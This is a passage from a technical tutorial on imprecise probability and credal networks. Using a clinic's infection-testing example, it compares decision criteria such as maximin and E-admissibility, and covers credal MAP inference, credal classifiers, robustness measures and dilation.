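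|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | don't treat | either | either |
| Maximality | don't treat | either | either |
| E-admissibility | don't treat | either | either |
| Maximin | don't treat | don't treat | treat |

With shared parameters, the expected cost is between 2.01 and 2.78 for treatment and between 0.51 and 2.31 for no treatment. Each option has the lower expected cost for some permitted values of s and f, so only maximin gives a choice between them. It selects no treatment, which has the lower maximum expected cost. With separate rows, the highest expected costs are 2.84 for treatment and 2.90 for no treatment, so maximin narrowly favors treatment.

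Modeling the shared kit can therefore reverse the maximin choice. But under the other three criteria, as Troffaes points out, a smaller set of distributions can only shorten the list of acceptable options. Maximin also doesn't compare the cost of each mistake with the cost of the alternative. With separate rows, not treating costs at most 1.14 more than treating, while treating can cost 2.48 more than not treating. A clinic that wanted to limit this difference, known as regret, would not treat.

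Interval dominance can keep an option that is worse for every permitted value of f₁. Suppose an infection costs a further 10 units whether or not the clinic treats it. In the one-way case, treating then costs between 3.81 and 4.98, and not treating costs between 1.98 and 4.81. Interval dominance keeps both options because these intervals overlap, even though not treating is cheaper for every permitted value of f₁. Maximality compares the options under the same distribution, so it rejects treatment.

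Interval dominance is faster to check than maximality. With ten options, it needs 20 bounds, while maximality needs 90, one for each ordered pair. Interval dominance never removes an option that maximality or E-admissibility would keep, so Troffaes recommends it as a first filter.

### A third option

When there are only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Suppose the clinic can also keep the patient under observation, at a cost of 2.15 whether or not the patient is infected. Treating costs less than observation if p is above 0.283, and not treating costs less than observation if p is below 0.307. Every value of p falls in at least one of these ranges, so observation is never the cheapest option and is therefore not E-admissible.

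It is still maximal for the shared range of 0.073 to 0.329, because neither alternative has a lower cost throughout that range. It is also the maximin choice, since its highest cost is 2.15, compared with 2.31 for no treatment and 2.78 for treatment.

Troffaes uses bets on a coin to argue against options of this kind. In the clinic's case, treating with probability 0.7 and not treating with probability 0.3 has an expected cost of 2.1, whether the patient is infected (0.3 × 7) or uninfected (0.7 × 3). Observation costs 2.15, so choosing at random is better whatever p is. If the decision-maker can randomize, maximality and E-admissibility agree again.

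The argument is convincing for bets, but a clinic can hardly draw lots to decide on treatment, so observation is a reasonable hedge there. Whatever the true probability is, some other option has a lower loss than observation, but the clinic doesn't know which one, and treating by mistake could bring a loss 0.63 higher than observing.

### Decisions as table entries

Some problems involve too many decisions to list every option. An influence diagram represents such a problem as a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for their costs or benefits. De Campos and Ji (2012), in *Strategy Selection in Influence Diagrams using Imprecise Probabilities*, turn this diagram into a credal network. Each decision becomes a variable whose probabilities may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each cost or benefit becomes a yes-or-no variable whose probability is the payoff, rescaled to lie between 0 and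 1. Maximizing the sum of these payoff probabilities finds the best strategy, and the corners chosen for the decision variables show which actions to take.

In the clinic's problem, a cost of 0 becomes 1, a cost of 3 becomes 4/7 and a cost of 7 becomes 0. With the table entries set to the midpoints of their ranges, treating scores 0.642 and not treating scores 0.835, so the better choice is not to treat.

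De Campos and Ji note that the other tables may also have ranges. But the same maximization then picks the most favorable table entries along with the best actions. That amounts to maximax, which chooses the option whose best case is better than any other option's, and few clinics would want to make decisions that way.

### The most probable assignment

People often want the most probable combination of values, such as the set of diseases that best explains a patient's symptoms. For an ordinary Bayesian network, this is a MAP (maximum a posteriori) query. In a marginal MAP query, they want the most probable values of some variables while others remain unobserved.

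In a credal network, each assignment has a range of probabilities, so there is more than one way to rank the assignments. *Credal Marginal MAP* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2023) defines maximax MAP as the task of finding the assignment with the highest upper probability, and maximin MAP as the task of finding the one with the highest lower probability.

Maximin and maximax can disagree even in the two-test network. After a single positive test, the joint probability of infection and this result is between 0.07 and 0.09, and the joint probability of no infection and this result is between 0.045 and 0.135. Maximin compares the lower bounds and picks "infected", while maximax compares the upper bounds and picks "not infected".

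Dividing the score by the probability of the evidence can also change which assignment wins. This never happens in an ordinary network, because every assignment is divided by the same number. In the credal network, division gives a probability of infection given the positive test between 0.341 and 0.667, and a probability of no infection between 0.333 and 0.659. "Infected" now has both the higher lower bound and the higher upper bound. A user should therefore check which score a program uses.

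Marginal MAP queries are harder than computing bounds because the algorithm has to search through assignments and compute a bound for each one. The exact methods from 2023 could handle networks of at most 10 variables, with 5 in the assignment. For larger networks, Marinescu and colleagues used local search, which changes one value at a time and scores each assignment with loopy 2U.

They tested this on random networks of up to 200 variables and on credal versions of 22 real networks. Simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse assignment to escape a dead end, was usually the fastest. It returned answers for all the test problems on 20 of the 22 real networks. On 100 random networks with 200 variables each, half of the variables being in the assignment, it took 211 seconds on average but matched the best known answer only 14 times. Taboo search, which avoids recently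 visited assignments, took 2,144 seconds and matched it every time. The best known answer was the best that any of the tested methods found, since the exact methods couldn't run.

One example is the network for the 1951 estimate about Yugoslavia. The most probable combination is that the Soviets do not decide to invade, do not attack and do not invade. Its exact probability range is 0.459 to 0.765. Local search found the same combination, but loopy 2U estimated its lower probability as 0.305, far below the exact 0.459.

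*Branch and Bound Search for Exact MAP Inference in Credal Networks* (Marinescu, Cozman and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer exact method for both the maximax and maximin tasks. It uses branch and bound, as multilinear programming solvers do, but it branches by assigning values to the variables one at a time instead of dividing the ranges of table entries.

The search also takes advantage of independent parts of the network by using an AND/OR search space. One infection variable and twenty tests have about two million complete assignments. But once the infection variable has a value, the algorithm can choose the most probable result for each test separately, so it considers only 2 × 20 × 2 = 80 cases.

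The method bounds the scores that a partial assignment can lead to by splitting a large calculation into smaller ones and bounding each separately. Cost shifting then tightens the bound by moving factors between the pieces without changing their product. In experiments on random and realistic networks, the search scaled to large, complex problems and still gave exact answers.

### Classifiers that return several answers

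An ordinary classifier returns the most probable class, while a credal classifier returns every class that its decision criterion can't reject. The credal classifier gives a single answer only if the probability ranges let the criterion reject all the other classes.

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the two-test network with separate rows is a credal classifier with a threshold of 0.5. It returns "not infected" after one positive and one negative result, and "infected" after two positives. After a single positive test, the range of 0.341 to 0.667 includes 0.5, so it returns both classes.

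More data can settle such a case. If the trials had ten times as many patients and the same proportions of positive results, the imprecise Dirichlet model would give a range of 0.590 to 0.640 after a single positive test, and the classifier would return only "infected". An ordinary classifier that used the midpoints of the original ranges would have returned "not infected" with a probability of 0.53, without indicating that the trials were small.

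With two classes, an answer that includes both is only a warning. With ten classes, narrowing the possibilities to two can be very useful.

Neural networks can also produce credal sets. Wang (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains several models under different assumptions about how much future data may differ from the training data. Each class's range runs from the lowest to the highest probability the models give it. Wang argues that the usual ensembles, whose members differ only in their random starting values, mainly measure how sensitive training is to those values.

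### How much change a decision survives

An analyst can also widen the ranges until the decision changes, instead of fixing them and checking the decision. If all the ranges in the two-test network grow from their midpoints at the same rate, the decision not to treat first fails when they reach about 64 percent of their stated widths with separate rows, and about 87 percent with shared parameters.

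De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci (2014), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models*, measure how much all the parameters can change at once before the most probable assignment changes. For a given amount of change, their algorithm alters each table in the way that most lowers the current assignment's probability relative to the alternatives, then finds the most probable alternative. If the current assignment is still more probable, it remains so under every permitted change. Repeating the check with different amounts of change gives the largest amount for which this holds.

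De Bock and colleagues say the check takes essentially as much computation as finding the assignment itself. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, pointed out that in practice the check takes about as many such searches as there are variables. That is still far less work than trying combinations of corners.

In tests on recognizing facial movements in posed images and on several public classification datasets, robustness correlated strongly with accuracy. A credal classifier returns more than one class when its ranges are wide enough to change the prediction, so it should tend to return several classes in cases that an ordinary classifier often gets wrong. The correlation doesn't show how often it will do so, which depends on the data and the width of the ranges.

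More recent work applies the idea to individual predictions. *Robustness quantification* (2025) defines a prediction as robust if every distribution in a neighborhood of the learned one gives the predicted class a higher probability than any other. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) connects this to credal classifiers by noting that a prediction stops being robust exactly when the credal classifier for that neighborhood returns more than one class.

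One of the measures in *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) mixes the learned joint distribution with any other distribution, which gets weight ε. In the worst case, all of this weight goes to the rival class together with the observed results. If the predicted class leads by d in joint probability, it therefore stays ahead as long as ε is below d/(1 + d). For the midpoint entries of the two-test network, this gives:

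| Results | Predicted class | Its probability | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| two negative | not infected | 0.995 | 0.420 |
| one positive, one negative | not infected | 0.835 | 0.061 |
| two positive | infected | 0.877 | 0.052 |
| one positive, no second test | not infected | 0.529 | 0.010 |

The prediction after two positives is more certain than the one after mixed results but less robust, so robustness needs to be checked even when the probability is high. Two positives are rarer than mixed results (0.073 compared with 0.097), so a smaller error in the joint distribution can change which class is most probable.

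The clinic's threshold of 0.30 makes its decision less robust than the classification. After one positive and one negative result, the classification "not infected" holds for ε up to 0.061, but the decision not to treat holds only up to 0.018.

### Dilation

Evidence can widen a range, although people usually expect it to narrow one. Let X be the toss of a fair coin and Y an independent toss of a coin whose probability of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody looks at both coins and reports whether they differ (Z).

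Before the report, the probability that X is heads is exactly 1/2. The coins differ with probability 1/2 too, whatever q is. If they do differ, X is heads only if Y is tails, so

P(X heads | differ) = (1/2)(1 − q) / (1/2) = 1 − q

This can be anything from 0 to 1. If the coins match, the probability is q, which has the same range. So either report replaces an exact probability with complete ignorance. This effect, where every possible result of an observation widens the range, is called dilation.

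Evidence can widen a range without causing dilation. In the two-test network, the probability of infection is exactly 0.10 before any test. It is between 0.341 and 0.667 after a positive first test, and between 0.012 and 0.038 after a negative one. Either result turns the exact value into a range, but neither range contains 0.10, so the test is informative whatever its result.

Critics object that in the coin example, we know in advance that our probability for X will become the range from 0 to 1, whatever we hear. If we are going to end up completely ignorant about X, it is hard to see why we should assign it a probability of exactly 1/2 now.

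Dilation can also make free information seem harmful. Suppose a bet pays 3 if X is heads and loses 2 if it is tails. Before the report, the bet's expected value is 0.50. After the report, its lowest expected value is −2, so someone who uses maximin declines the bet. That person would pay up to 0.50 to avoid hearing the report. This can't happen to someone who has a single probability distribution and maximizes expected gain, because they can always ignore the report.

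Defenders reply to the first objection that the two ranges are linked. If q is 0.9, the probability of heads is 0.1 after "differ" and 0.9 after "match", which average to 1/2, and the same is true for every other value of q. The original 1/2 and the later ranges are therefore consistent, and they seem to conflict only if we ignore the distributions behind the ranges. The report of "match" or "differ" also changes the situation, because it ties the fair coin to one we know nothing about.

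This doesn't remove the problem with the bet. One solution is to choose a plan before hearing the report. "Accept the bet whatever the report is" has an expected value of 0.50 for every q, while "accept only if the coins differ" could have an expected value as low as −1, so the first plan is the maximin choice. But the bettor has to stick to it after hearing the report, when declining would be the maximin choice. E-admissibility permits either accepting or declining at that point.

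A Bayesian can avoid dilation by putting a distribution on q. If its mean is 1/2, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 after either report. This is reasonable if there is a reason to treat heads and tails alike, but the result depends entirely on that assumption. For decisions made in stages, fixing a plan in advance seems better because it doesn't require inventing a distribution.

Missing data can have the same effect. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a perfectly accurate test for a disease that 1 percent of people have. If a result is missing and nothing is known about why, the probability of "no disease" can be anything from 0 to 1, rather than the original 0.99, because the laboratory might lose only negative results or only positive ones. They accept this as a consequence of the ignorance, and say that the way to reduce that ignorance is to find out how results go missing.

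The two-test network gives a less extreme range. Suppose the first test is positive, the second result is missing, and all entries are at their midpoints. If the loss does not depend on the result, the probability of infection is 0.47, which is above the clinic's threshold of 0.30, so the clinic should treat. If the loss could depend on the result, the probability lies between 0.165, the value for a negative second result, and 0.877, the value for a positive one. The threshold is inside this range, so the clinic should ask the laboratory what happened to the sample before deciding.
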